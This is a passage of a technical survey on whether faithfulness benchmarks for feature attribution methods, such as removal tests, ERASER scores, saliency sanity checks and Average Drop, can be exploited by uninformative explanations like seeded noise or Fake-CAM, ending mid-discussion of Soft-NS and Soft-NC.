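# Do faithfulness benchmarks for feature attribution reward methods that exploit the test?

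## What faithfulness benchmarks measure, and what would count as exploiting one

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input mattered. The parts are pixels in an image, words in a text, or columns in a table. For an image, the scores form a heat map, also called a saliency map. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods over the past decade or so. Faithfulness benchmarks are meant to rank them by how accurately their scores reflect what the model relied on.

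Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a cow in a meadow as "cow". A saliency map might highlight the animal or the grass. If the classifier relies on the grass, it may well fail on a cow standing on a beach, so it matters whether the map is right. For a sentiment model that rates "A superb and moving film" as positive, an attribution is five numbers, one per word, perhaps 0.4 each for "superb" and "moving" and 0 for the rest.

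The methods differ in how they arrive at the numbers. The simplest takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel, so that a pixel scores high if a tiny change to it would move the output a lot; Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to draw saliency maps for deep image networks. LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), hides random sets of words or image patches, records the model's outputs and fits a small linear model to them, whose weights become the scores. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which builds on the Shapley value from cooperative game theory: a feature's score is the change in output when it joins a set of other features, in a weighted average over all such sets. Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic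 Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), adds up gradients along a straight line from a blank baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

These methods can give very different numbers for the same prediction. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) give the example of a one-feature model, $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$, at $x=1$. The output there is 0.993 higher than at a baseline of 0, and integrated gradients attributes all of that difference to the feature. The gradient at $x=1$ is only 0.034 because the curve has flattened out, so a gradient map makes the feature look nearly irrelevant. Both calculations are correct. Sarpong and Commey also report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks using real models and found a median rank correlation below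 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Users therefore need some way to choose among the methods.

### Removal tests

The natural way to choose between attribution methods would be to compare their attributions with the features the model actually uses, but normally nobody knows which features those are. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary cancer detector. Its training X-rays come from a general hospital and a cancer centre, and the cancer centre adds a small timestamp to the corner of its images. Since the centre sees far more cancer, the model may learn to use the timestamp. An attribution method ought to expose this, but to check whether it does, one would already have to know that the model uses the timestamp, and the model could equally well ignore it and use real medical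 signs.

Human annotations are not a reliable test of faithfulness either. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, describe a model that recognises a car partly by the road under it. A benchmark that compares saliency maps with a hand-drawn box around the car will penalise a map that correctly shows the road. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, go further and argue that people cannot judge faithfulness at all, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

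Removal tests are the usual substitute. The tester takes the features that an explanation ranks highest, deletes them (or keeps only them), runs the model again and records how far its confidence moves. If the model really relied on those features, its confidence should collapse without them and hold up on them alone. Write $f(x)$ for the model's confidence in its predicted class on the full input $x$, and $x^{(k)}$ for the input after $k$ removals, highest-ranked first. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, scored heat maps by the area over the perturbation curve, which is the average fall in confidence over $L$ steps:

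$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \big(f(x)-f(x^{(k)})\big)\Big\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for an average over all test images, and a larger area is better. Each step overwrote a 9-by-9-pixel square with random values, and the test stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image.

Petsiuk and colleagues used the area under the curve instead and ran the removal to the end. Let $x_{-q}$ be the image without its top-ranked fraction $q$ of pixels, and $x_{+q}$ a blank or blurred canvas that shows only that fraction. Then

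$$\text{Deletion}=\int_0^1 f(x_{-q})\,dq,\qquad \text{Insertion}=\int_0^1 f(x_{+q})\,dq$$

A good explanation gets a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two differences. If $e$ is the set of words that the explanation selects and $x\setminus e$ is the rest of the text,

$$\text{Comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\setminus e),\qquad \text{Sufficiency}=f(e)-f(x)$$

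DeYoung and colleagues wrote sufficiency with the opposite sign, but *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) reversed it so that higher is better for both scores. Their sum is $f(e)-f(x\setminus e)$, which cannot exceed 1. When a method gives every word a graded score, ERASER can also average the results over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words.

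### An example with two words

Suppose the sentiment model outputs 0.9 if "superb" or "moving" is present and 0.1 otherwise. On "A superb and moving film" it outputs 0.9. Four possible explanations score as follows.

| Words in the explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0 | 0 |
| moving | 0 | 0 |
| superb, moving | 0.8 | 0 |
| film | 0 | −0.8 |

An explanation that lists only "superb" is faithful, because that word alone is enough to produce 0.9. But when "superb" is removed, "moving" keeps the output at 0.9, so comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, the same score as for "film", a word the model doesn't use. Zhou and colleagues raise this problem for any model that computes an OR of two active inputs, because a removal test assigns zero importance to whichever input is removed first.

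Comprehensiveness is meant to penalise an incomplete list, and "superb" is only half of the list, but a score of 0 does not distinguish half a list from a wrong one. Sufficiency does distinguish them here, since "superb" scores 0, the best this model allows, and "film" scores −0.8. However, adding "moving" to "superb" does not raise the sufficiency score.

Scoring a full ranking helps only partly. Suppose the five words are removed one at a time, and the deletion score is the area under the straight lines joining the resulting confidences. A ranking with "superb" first and "moving" second scores 0.34. A ranking with "superb" first and "moving" last scores 0.82, the same as one with both words at the bottom. This happens because removal tests rely on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, that different parts of the input contribute independently of each other. The assumption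 does not hold for a model in which one word can substitute for another.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model loses something. Usefulness is a separate property, defined as how much an explanation improves a person's performance at a stated task, such as predicting the model's output or spotting its errors. However, in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that some papers used one term for different quantities and others used different terms for the same quantity.

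An explanation can have any one of these properties without the other two. If a classifier relies on faint noise spread across the whole photograph, a map that records this exactly is faithful, but it looks like static, and a person who studies it will predict the model's next output no better than before. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) describes a milder case, in which a map correctly shows that a model identifies a cat by the grass. The map scores badly against an outline of the cat, but it would help somebody who was looking for that flaw.

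For the same grass-reliant model, a neat heat map of the cat would be plausible but unfaithful. It would misrepresent what the model relied on and lead the user to expect success on a cat indoors. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it. They call this possibly the worst case.

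They imagine a useful but unfaithful system, which highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users perform better because they trust the nicer-looking explanations, but the highlights don't reflect the model's reasoning. The explanations wouldn't even have to look plausible. If the system highlighted the first word of the text when the model was right and the last word when it was wrong, users who had learned the code would catch every error without mistaking the highlights for the model's reasons. Better performance in a study with people therefore doesn't prove that explanations are faithful.

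### Why masked inputs are a problem

Every standard removal test runs the model on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those it trained on. Film reviews rarely contain text like "A and moving film", and ordinary photographs do not contain squares of random colour. A model's output on such inputs can be close to arbitrary. The rule in the example above fixed the output for every fragment of the sentence, but a real model has no such rule. Hooker and colleagues pointed out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that, without retraining on masked data, it is unclear whether a fall in performance comes from the lost information or from the artefacts that masking introduces.

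Masking can also add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues noted that an oval patch of a photograph on a plain canvas may look like a balloon to a classifier. They therefore started insertion from a blurred copy of the photograph, which has no sharp edges. For deletion they still replaced pixels with a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

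Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, thought that Hooker and colleagues' complaint was not strong enough. They argued that, for one particular trained model, the output clearly changes because the features changed. Their own argument concerns where that output comes from. Suppose BERT, a language model, is trained to rate single words as positive or negative, and a word is "removed" by replacing it with a placeholder token. Every masked input is then the same lone placeholder, which never appeared in training, so the output depends largely on things like the random starting weights and the training settings. Comprehensiveness subtracts that output from the original confidence, so the score depends on them as well. Two models that treat real words alike could therefore get different scores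 for the same explanation.

### Goodhart's law and two tests for exploitation

Goodhart's law started as an observation about monetary policy. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Goodhart noticed that statistical regularities tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control, and Strathern later gave the law its familiar form: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Hsia and colleagues applied the law to removal scores. DeYoung and colleagues, whose ERASER benchmark includes such scores, called how to measure faithfulness an open question and preferred the name "results board" to "leaderboard", but a published score still gives people something to maximise.

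A method exploits a benchmark when it raises its score without conveying anything more about what the model relies on for ordinary inputs. A method that improves its deletion score by finding the pixels the model relies on is not exploiting the benchmark, even if its developers tuned it on that score. Since nobody can directly check which pixels those are, tests for exploitation must be indirect.

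One way to test a benchmark is to enter a control explanation, which carries no information about the model's reasoning, and see whether it outranks real methods. The control can be a random ranking or the output of an edge detector. Samek and colleagues included a random ordering from the start, and it beat the gradient maps on SUN397, a collection of scene photographs. This doesn't show that the benchmark is flawed, because the two other kinds of heat map in the comparison beat the random ordering, and Samek and colleagues attributed the gradient maps' failure to the photographs, which lay outside the classifier's training data. A control that beats one method may only show that the method is weak, but the result is much harder to dismiss if the control beats every method, or beats an explanation supported by independent evidence.

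The other test is to hold the explanation fixed and see whether the score can still rise. If the highlighted words and the model's predictions on ordinary inputs stay the same, a higher score cannot reflect a better explanation. Hsia and colleagues found that comprehensiveness and sufficiency failed both tests. They wrapped a text classifier in a program that recognises masked inputs and changes the model's confidence only on those. The scores rose, though the predictions and explanations for ordinary texts did not change. Random highlights scored higher with the wrapper than real methods did without it.

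Both tests will miss some cases, because an explanation can change and beat every control while its gain still comes from masking artefacts. It therefore helps to know that someone seeking a higher score can adjust the explanation, the model or the evaluator's settings. Adjusting the explanation can be as simple as changing its sharpness. In *Making Sense of Dependence*, Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022) observed that sharp maps score better on deletion and spread-out maps score better on insertion. As the grid behind their own maps became finer, deletion improved from 0.097 to 0.090 while insertion worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. The wrapper of Hsia and colleagues adjusts the model.

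The evaluator chooses the colour that replaces deleted pixels, the fraction of the input to remove and the canvas on which insertion begins. Petsiuk and colleagues reported that their blurred canvas raised the insertion scores of all methods. This need not change their ranking if all methods are tested on the same canvas. But some attribution methods use their own baseline, such as a black image, and Fel warns that a test that fills deleted pixels with the same baseline may favour them.

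## Randomised models and edge detectors: the sanity checks for saliency maps

An edge detector marks the places in an image where brightness changes sharply. It uses no classifier and no training data, so its output cannot explain a classifier's prediction, although it may look like an explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared edge-detector outputs with saliency maps for an image classifier and found some of them strikingly similar. They proposed two tests that an edge detector is bound to fail. Unlike removal tests, which alter the image and keep the model fixed, these tests alter what the model has learned and check whether the map for the same image changes.

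### Randomising the weights and the labels

The first test randomises the model's weights. The tester draws a saliency map for the trained network, replaces the weights of the top layer (the one nearest the output) with random numbers, and draws the map again. The tester then repeats this for each layer below until no trained weights remain. A variant randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained. If the map depends on what the network learned, it should change substantially.

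In the second test, the tester shuffles the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 may carry the label 7, and trains a fresh copy of the network on them. Adebayo and colleagues trained each copy until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Each copy did no better than chance on new images. A map that looks the same for this network and a properly trained one cannot reveal anything about how images relate to labels.

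*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* ran the weights test in 17 steps on Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. It ran both the weights test and the labels test on smaller networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (clothing). It compared maps by the rank correlation of their pixel scores, once with signs and once with absolute values. For ImageNet, it added two measures of visual structure: the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches, and the correlation between histograms of edge directions. As a reference point, it compared gradient maps with pure noise, and all four measures were within 0.002 of zero.

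Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heat map from the network's last convolutional layer, passed both tests. However, Grad-CAM's SSIM scores stayed among the highest, along with those of the methods that failed.

Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. It failed because its maps hardly changed however much of the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps, also failed. For a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray, the guided backpropagation map with trained weights was virtually indistinguishable from the map with random weights. Training on shuffled labels did alter the method's maps of MNIST digits, but most of the digit still got positive scores.

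Results were mixed for integrated gradients and gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value. A bird was still recognisable in their maps after several blocks of Inception v3 were randomised, and the rank correlation between the absolute values of the original and new maps stayed high. But when signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

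### Why a saliency map can resemble an edge detector's output

Adebayo and colleagues used a tiny network to show where the edges come from. It slides a single 3-by-3 filter $w$ over the image, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the filter's response is positive and 0 elsewhere. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\sum_{m=-1}^{1}\sum_{n=-1}^{1} a_{i+m,\,j+n}\,w_{mn}$$

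The filter is the same everywhere, so the gradient can vary only with the pattern of ones and zeros around the pixel. That pattern is constant within a patch of uniform sky, so the map is flat there. The pattern changes at the outline of a bird, so a line appears in the map even if the filter has learned nothing.

Methods that multiply by the input reproduce the image more directly. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random vectors instead of gradients, the structure of the image dominated the result, especially for sparse images. An MNIST digit remains visible after multiplication by almost any vector, because the black background pixels have the value zero and stay zero.

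A person who sees a saliency map that outlines a bird may conclude that the classifier recognised the bird by its shape, as a person would. Adebayo and colleagues warn of this confirmation bias. Choosing methods by eye therefore rewards plausibility. Recent evidence from medical imaging suggests that plausible maps can differ a good deal on other measures. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested saliency methods on a classifier of breast MRI scans. Most of the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion in malignant cases, yet their deletion scores ranged from 0.336 to 0.447, where lower is better and a random ranking scored 0.512.

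### Signs and black pixels

The dispute over these tests began before the main paper came out. A workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), had reported that random networks gave maps similar to those of trained ones for methods including integrated gradients. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two inventors of integrated gradients, replied in a note about that paper and traced the result to two choices in the analysis.

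The first choice was to take absolute values, which treats evidence for a class the same as evidence against it. When the signs were kept, the correlation between trained and randomised networks on MNIST fell to 0.

The second was to include black pixels. The baseline for integrated gradients was a black image, and a pixel equal to its baseline always scores exactly 0. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, so any two maps of the same digit agree on most pixels, whichever networks produced them. Sundararajan and Taly showed that two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 once half of their entries are zeros in the same places. When they left out the black pixels but still used absolute values, the correlation levelled off at about 0.4. Multiplying the same digit by two unrelated random vectors gives maps that correlate at 0.424, so the remaining similarity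 comes from the digit.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues reported both signed and unsigned correlations and no longer listed integrated gradients as a failure. They still objected that the map could mislead a viewer. Sundararajan and Taly largely accepted this. They recommended showing positive and negative scores separately, agreed that visualisation needed more work, and said they had not shown integrated gradients to be trustworthy.

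### The choice of task

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected to the tasks used in the checks. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network has to rely on the digit and a random network will probably respond to it too. A faithful method would then produce similar maps for both networks and fail the check. ImageNet photographs, which often show one centred object, may have the same problem.

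They put this in causal terms. The task affects both what the trained model learns and which images the tester uses, so it confounds the comparison between trained and random models. Their remedy is to average over tasks. If $S(x;M)$ is the map of image $x$ for model $M$, $M_t$ is a model trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is a random one, the effect of training on the map is

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t \big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t\mid X=x)$$

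The original test uses only natural tasks. Yona and Greenfeld added tasks in which a trained model must rely on a part of the image that a random model would not. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete. In another, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed the test. On the paired photographs, its map for the trained network highlighted the espresso, while its map for a random network highlighted both pictures.

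This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, because one clear change is enough. But the evidence consists of example maps, with no similarity scores. It also doesn't help someone debugging an ordinary classifier such as the bone-age network, where the map looked the same whether or not the network had learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld themselves concluded that a carefully run check may be too weak to separate the existing methods. The results may also not carry over to other kinds of data, since Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that the conclusions about images did not transfer directly to text.

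### What survives when the top layers are random

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) started from the finding that a removal test and the weights test ranked attribution methods in roughly opposite orders. For the removal test, they replaced the 30 highest-ranked regions in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with patches from a blurred copy. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer, clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients on this test.

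One reason is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, whether trained or random, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank in both cases. When Binder and colleagues randomised the upper layers of VGG-16, another image network, LRP maps still highlighted facial features and the outline of a fish, and still marked the lake and the grass as irrelevant. Many networks, including ResNet-34, also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. Randomising a single late layer of ResNet-34 left its scores for the 1,000 classes strongly correlated with their old values, so a faithful map should hardly change.

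Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay strong. Suppose a neuron receives equal numbers of strong and weak inputs, with every strong input at least ten times as large as any weak one, and its weights are random with mean zero. Binder and colleagues prove that when the strong inputs have a positive total effect, the chance that the weak ones match or exceed it is at most about 3%.

These arguments explain why a good map may change slowly as randomisation moves down through the layers. They explain much less well why a map would stay the same when every layer is random, as Adebayo and colleagues reported for guided backpropagation. The removal test cannot settle the question because, as Binder and colleagues admit, it relies on partly implausible images. Several of them had also helped to develop LRP, and Sundararajan and Taly had helped to develop integrated gradients, so both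 groups were defending their own methods, though anyone can check the proofs.

Their other criticism concerns the similarity measures. For patches $A$ and $B$ at the same place in two maps, SSIM is the product of two fractions. One compares the patches' average scores and cannot exceed 1. The other is

$$\frac{C+2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{C+\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)}$$

where $C$ is a constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero. This fraction is then close to zero as long as the variances are large compared with $C$. Rank correlation goes to zero as well. Low similarity is the goal of the test, so noise does extremely well. Gradients in deep networks are themselves noisy, which helps to explain why gradient maps did so well in 2018.

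### A map of noise that passes

A "saliency method" could use the model's weights and the image to seed a random number generator, then output the noise as its map. The same model and image would always give the same map, but changing even one weight would change the whole map. Its similarity scores would be about as close to zero as those that Adebayo and colleagues measured between gradient maps and noise, and no genuine saliency method could be expected to do better. It would also pass the labels test, because a network trained on shuffled labels has different weights.

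The map contains no information about which pixels the model used, so it is a control explanation, yet it gets a top score. A removal test would expose it because it ranks the pixels at random. Adding noise to a real method is a milder form of the same exploit. The noise makes the method's maps less similar after randomisation, so its score improves as its maps get worse.

Passing therefore shows only that the weights influence the map in some way, and Sarpong and Commey call the checks necessary but not sufficient. Failing can show that the map cannot help anyone find out what the model learned, but only if the tester keeps the signs of the attributions, randomises every layer and chooses a task on which trained and untrained networks should respond to different parts of the image. If any of these conditions is missing, a faithful method may fail.

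Binder and colleagues recommend treating the result as pass or fail, without ranking the methods that pass. This removes the reward for noise but leaves a test that is very easy to pass. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) tested ten methods, and all of them, including guided backpropagation, changed to some degree under randomisation. All ten therefore pass on a yes-or-no reading, although an edge detector would still fail.

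### Two repairs

Hedström and colleagues proposed two revised tests that avoid the problem of intact lower layers. One randomises the network from the bottom up, and the other uses only a fully random network. For VGG-16 and ResNet-18, accuracy on ImageNet fell to chance as soon as one layer was random, whether randomisation started at the top or the bottom. But the maps changed faster when it started at the bottom, and guided backpropagation looked much more sensitive to the weights than in the original test.

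The first revision, Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomisation test"), is meant to remove the advantage of noisy maps. It adds noise to the image 50 times, averages the 50 resulting maps, and then compares the averages from the trained and randomised networks. The scores of gradient-based methods worsened the most. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Seeded noise would still pass, because two averages of unrelated noise are also unrelated.

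The second, Efficient MPRT, does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the values of each map into 100 bins and calculates the entropy $\xi$, which is low if most values fall into a few bins and high if they are evenly spread. With $e$ for the trained network's map and $\hat e$ for the fully random network's map, the score is

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

The idea is that a random network has nothing orderly to explain, so a faithful map of it should be more disordered. Seeded noise is equally disordered before and after randomisation, so it scores about 0. Hedström and colleagues included random attributions as a control, and these scored lower than under the original test. But in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad (which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image) ranked slightly below them. Guided backpropagation moved above the gradient methods,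 which reverses one of the best-known findings of 2018.

Hedström and colleagues compared the tests by checking whether each gave stable results after small disturbances to the image or the model and different results after large ones. The original test never came first across 16 combinations of dataset, network and methods, but the margins were small. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the efficient version averaged 0.65, the smooth one 0.62 and the original 0.61. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* had already applied reliability checks to other metrics in 2019.

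A stable test can still be exploited. A hypothetical attribution method could add noise to an edge detector's output, using more noise when the model is less certain. A confident trained network would get a clean edge map with low entropy, while a random network, which is usually unsure of the class, would get mostly noise, with high entropy. The method would do well on both Efficient MPRT and the original test, but its map would show only how confident the model is and nothing about which pixels the model relied on.

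### The tests in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the weights test, in several forms. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) followed the 2018 procedure, including the absolute rank correlation. *GeoXplain* (2026) applied the test to Aurora, a weather-forecasting model, randomising layers from the output back to the input. The maps became less similar to the originals as more layers were randomised, and they collapsed completely once the encoder and the part that first reads the input were also randomised. This is what one would expect from Binder and colleagues' argument about intact lower layers.

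*GNN-VIEW* (2026), also about weather models, randomised all the weights at once, with five seeds. It also compared each map with the input, which is useful because if the trained and random maps resemble both each other and the input, their similarity may simply come from the input.

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) tested whether its new method, SEAMS, depends on a network's weights, because its maps can look like the output of an edge detector. On 100 ImageNet images, maps from trained and fully random networks had a correlation of 0.278, and the regions they selected overlapped by only 4%. An edge detector would have had a correlation of 1 and an overlap of 100%, so SEAMS does depend on the weights. Seeded noise would have had a correlation near 0, so the correlation of 0.278 is no reason to prefer a noisier method.

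Some recent work still grades methods by how much their maps change. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomised ten layers chosen at random and scored each method as one minus the absolute correlation between the maps from before and after, counting higher scores as better. Seeded noise would get almost the maximum score. Flat maps are a separate problem because correlation is undefined for them. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), LIME and a version of SHAP produced flat maps for a random network whose output no longer depended on the image patches. These maps were accurate, but their similarity was set to 0 by convention, the same value that unrelated noise would get.

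The random network has also been a useful control outside saliency maps. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied it to sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into features that people may be able to interpret. In many settings, common quality scores were similar whether the language model was trained or random. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely reporting scores for a random model alongside those for the trained one.

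## Saliency maps built to maximise the score

Removal tests would catch the seeded noise map, but some can be exploited just as simply by highlighting almost the whole image. Other exploits take more work and involve searching for the map that scores best.

### Fake-CAM

The simple exploit concerns class activation maps (CAMs), the family that includes Grad-CAM. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces many small grids of numbers, called channels, and each channel responds to some visual pattern. A CAM for class $c$ is a weighted sum of the channels $A_k$ with negative values set to zero:

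$$\mathrm{CAM}_c(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A_k\Big)$$

The result is enlarged to the size of the image. CAM methods differ mainly in how they choose the weights $\alpha_k$. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each channel. *Score-CAM* (2020) uses each channel as a mask on the image and weights the channel by the mask's effect on the model's confidence.

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, called for objective scores of faithfulness in addition to human ratings and boxes drawn around objects. Two scores that researchers now use for CAMs are Average Drop and Average Increase. Both multiply the image by the map, which darkens the pixels with low scores, and run the model on the result. If $y_i$ is the confidence on full image $i$ and $o_i$ the confidence on the masked version, then over $N$ images

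$$\text{Average Drop}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_i \frac{\max(0,\,y_i-o_i)}{y_i},\qquad \text{Average Increase}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[o_i>y_i]$$

A low drop and a high increase are supposed to mean that the map kept the parts of the image that mattered. Neither formula accounts for how much of the image the map kept.

Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, exploited this omission with a method they called Fake-CAM. Its map is 1 everywhere except at the top-left corner, where it is 0. The masked image is therefore the original minus one corner, and the map says nothing about the model. These are some of their results for VGG-16 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, all in per cent:

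| Method | Average Drop (lower is better) | Average Increase (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 32.87 | 35.70 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 11.12 | 19.56 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 20.10 | 8.82 | 36.60 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 | 9.52 | 47.00 |

Fake-CAM easily wins on the first two scores. Its drop is tiny because almost none of the image is missing. Its increase is close to 50% because removing a corner raises the confidence about as often as it lowers it, and Average Increase counts any rise, however small.

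Poppi and colleagues wrote that the fake beat every real method on both scores for all six networks they tested. Their figures support this for Average Drop, but on Average Increase, Score-CAM scored higher than the fake on ResNet-101 (47.93 to 43.98) and ResNeXt-101 (47.70 to 42.43). Grad-CAM++ also scored slightly higher than the fake on ResNeXt-101.

The fake map scores worst on deletion on every network. It has the same value almost everywhere, so it gives no order in which to remove pixels, and the important ones are removed no earlier than the rest. It also scores worst on insertion on five of the six networks, but on VGG-16 it beats Grad-CAM by a wide margin. This may be due more to a weakness in Grad-CAM than to a flaw in insertion, since Grad-CAM also does badly on VGG-16 by Average Drop, and Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM both beat the fake map on insertion there.

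### A repair that penalises large maps

Poppi and colleagues proposed a combined score, ADCC, which is the harmonic mean of three quantities:

$$\mathrm{ADCC}=3\left(\frac{1}{\text{Coherency}}+\frac{1}{1-\text{Complexity}}+\frac{1}{1-\text{Average Drop}}\right)^{-1}$$

To measure coherency, the tester masks the image with its saliency map, generates a new map for the masked image and correlates the two maps, rescaling the result to run from 0 to 1. Complexity is the sum of the map's values, scaled so that a map of all ones gets 1. Because the overall score is a harmonic mean, it is close to zero if any of its three parts is, even if the other two are good. On VGG-16, Fake-CAM scored 0.01 out of 100 and Score-CAM scored 81.66.

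However, the fake method scores badly only on complexity. Its Average Drop is nearly perfect, and its coherency is 100% because its map never changes. Poppi and colleagues acknowledge that coherency is highest for a method that ignores changes in the image. That is an odd property to reward in an explanation of how a model responded to that image.

A dimmer version of the fake map could still score well on ADCC. Suppose a map gives every pixel 0.5, apart from one corner at 0 and another at 1. Its coherency is 1 and its complexity is about 0.5. If halving the brightness of the image reduced the network's confidence by 20%, the map would score $3/(1+2+1.25)=0.71$. Grad-CAM scored 0.54 on VGG-16, and the dim map would score higher than that as long as confidence fell by less than about 60%. ADCC therefore penalises large maps but doesn't measure whether the highlighted pixels are the ones the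 model used. It would also penalise a faithful map of a model that relies on the whole image.

Zhang, Torres and colleagues (2023) added a score called Average Gain in *Opti-CAM*. It measures how much confidence rises instead of how often, so the tiny rises that Fake-CAM produces score almost zero.

Average Drop and Average Increase were still in use in 2025, usually beside the newer scores. *JAFAR* (Couairon, Chambon and colleagues, 2025) used all of them to compare ways of enlarging the coarse grids behind Grad-CAM maps. SAPA, an older technique, had the best Average Drop (8.5) and Average Increase (32.7), but it produced the largest maps (complexity 69.6) and came second from last on ADCC. The paper's own method, also called JAFAR, had a worse Average Drop (17.4) but much smaller maps, and it won on ADCC with 73.3 to SAPA's 55.4. The size penalty in ADCC accounted for most of that gap,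 although JAFAR also had the higher Average Gain, which doesn't penalise size.

### Scores that depend on how much text survives

Some tests of language models have the same weakness. ERASER avoids it by making every method select the same percentage of words, but some newer tests use the attribution scores to decide how much of the input to keep. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines two of these newer tests, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, which Zhao and Shan introduced in 2024.

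Soft-NS is a version of sufficiency. If a word has an attribution score of 0.8, the test keeps it with probability 0.8 and otherwise replaces its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, with zeros. The tester then measures how far the model's predictions for the next word have moved. Let $D$ be that distance and $D_0$ the distance when every word is blank. Then

$$\text{Soft-NS}=\frac{\max(0,\,D_0-D)}{D_0}$$

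Soft-NC, the counterpart of comprehensiveness, removes each word with a probability equal to its score and reports $D/D_0$. The random masking was meant to avoid the drastic changes to the input caused by cutting all the top-ranked words at once. But under Soft-NS, a method that gives every word a high score keeps more of the text, so its result tends to rise whether or not it has found the right words.

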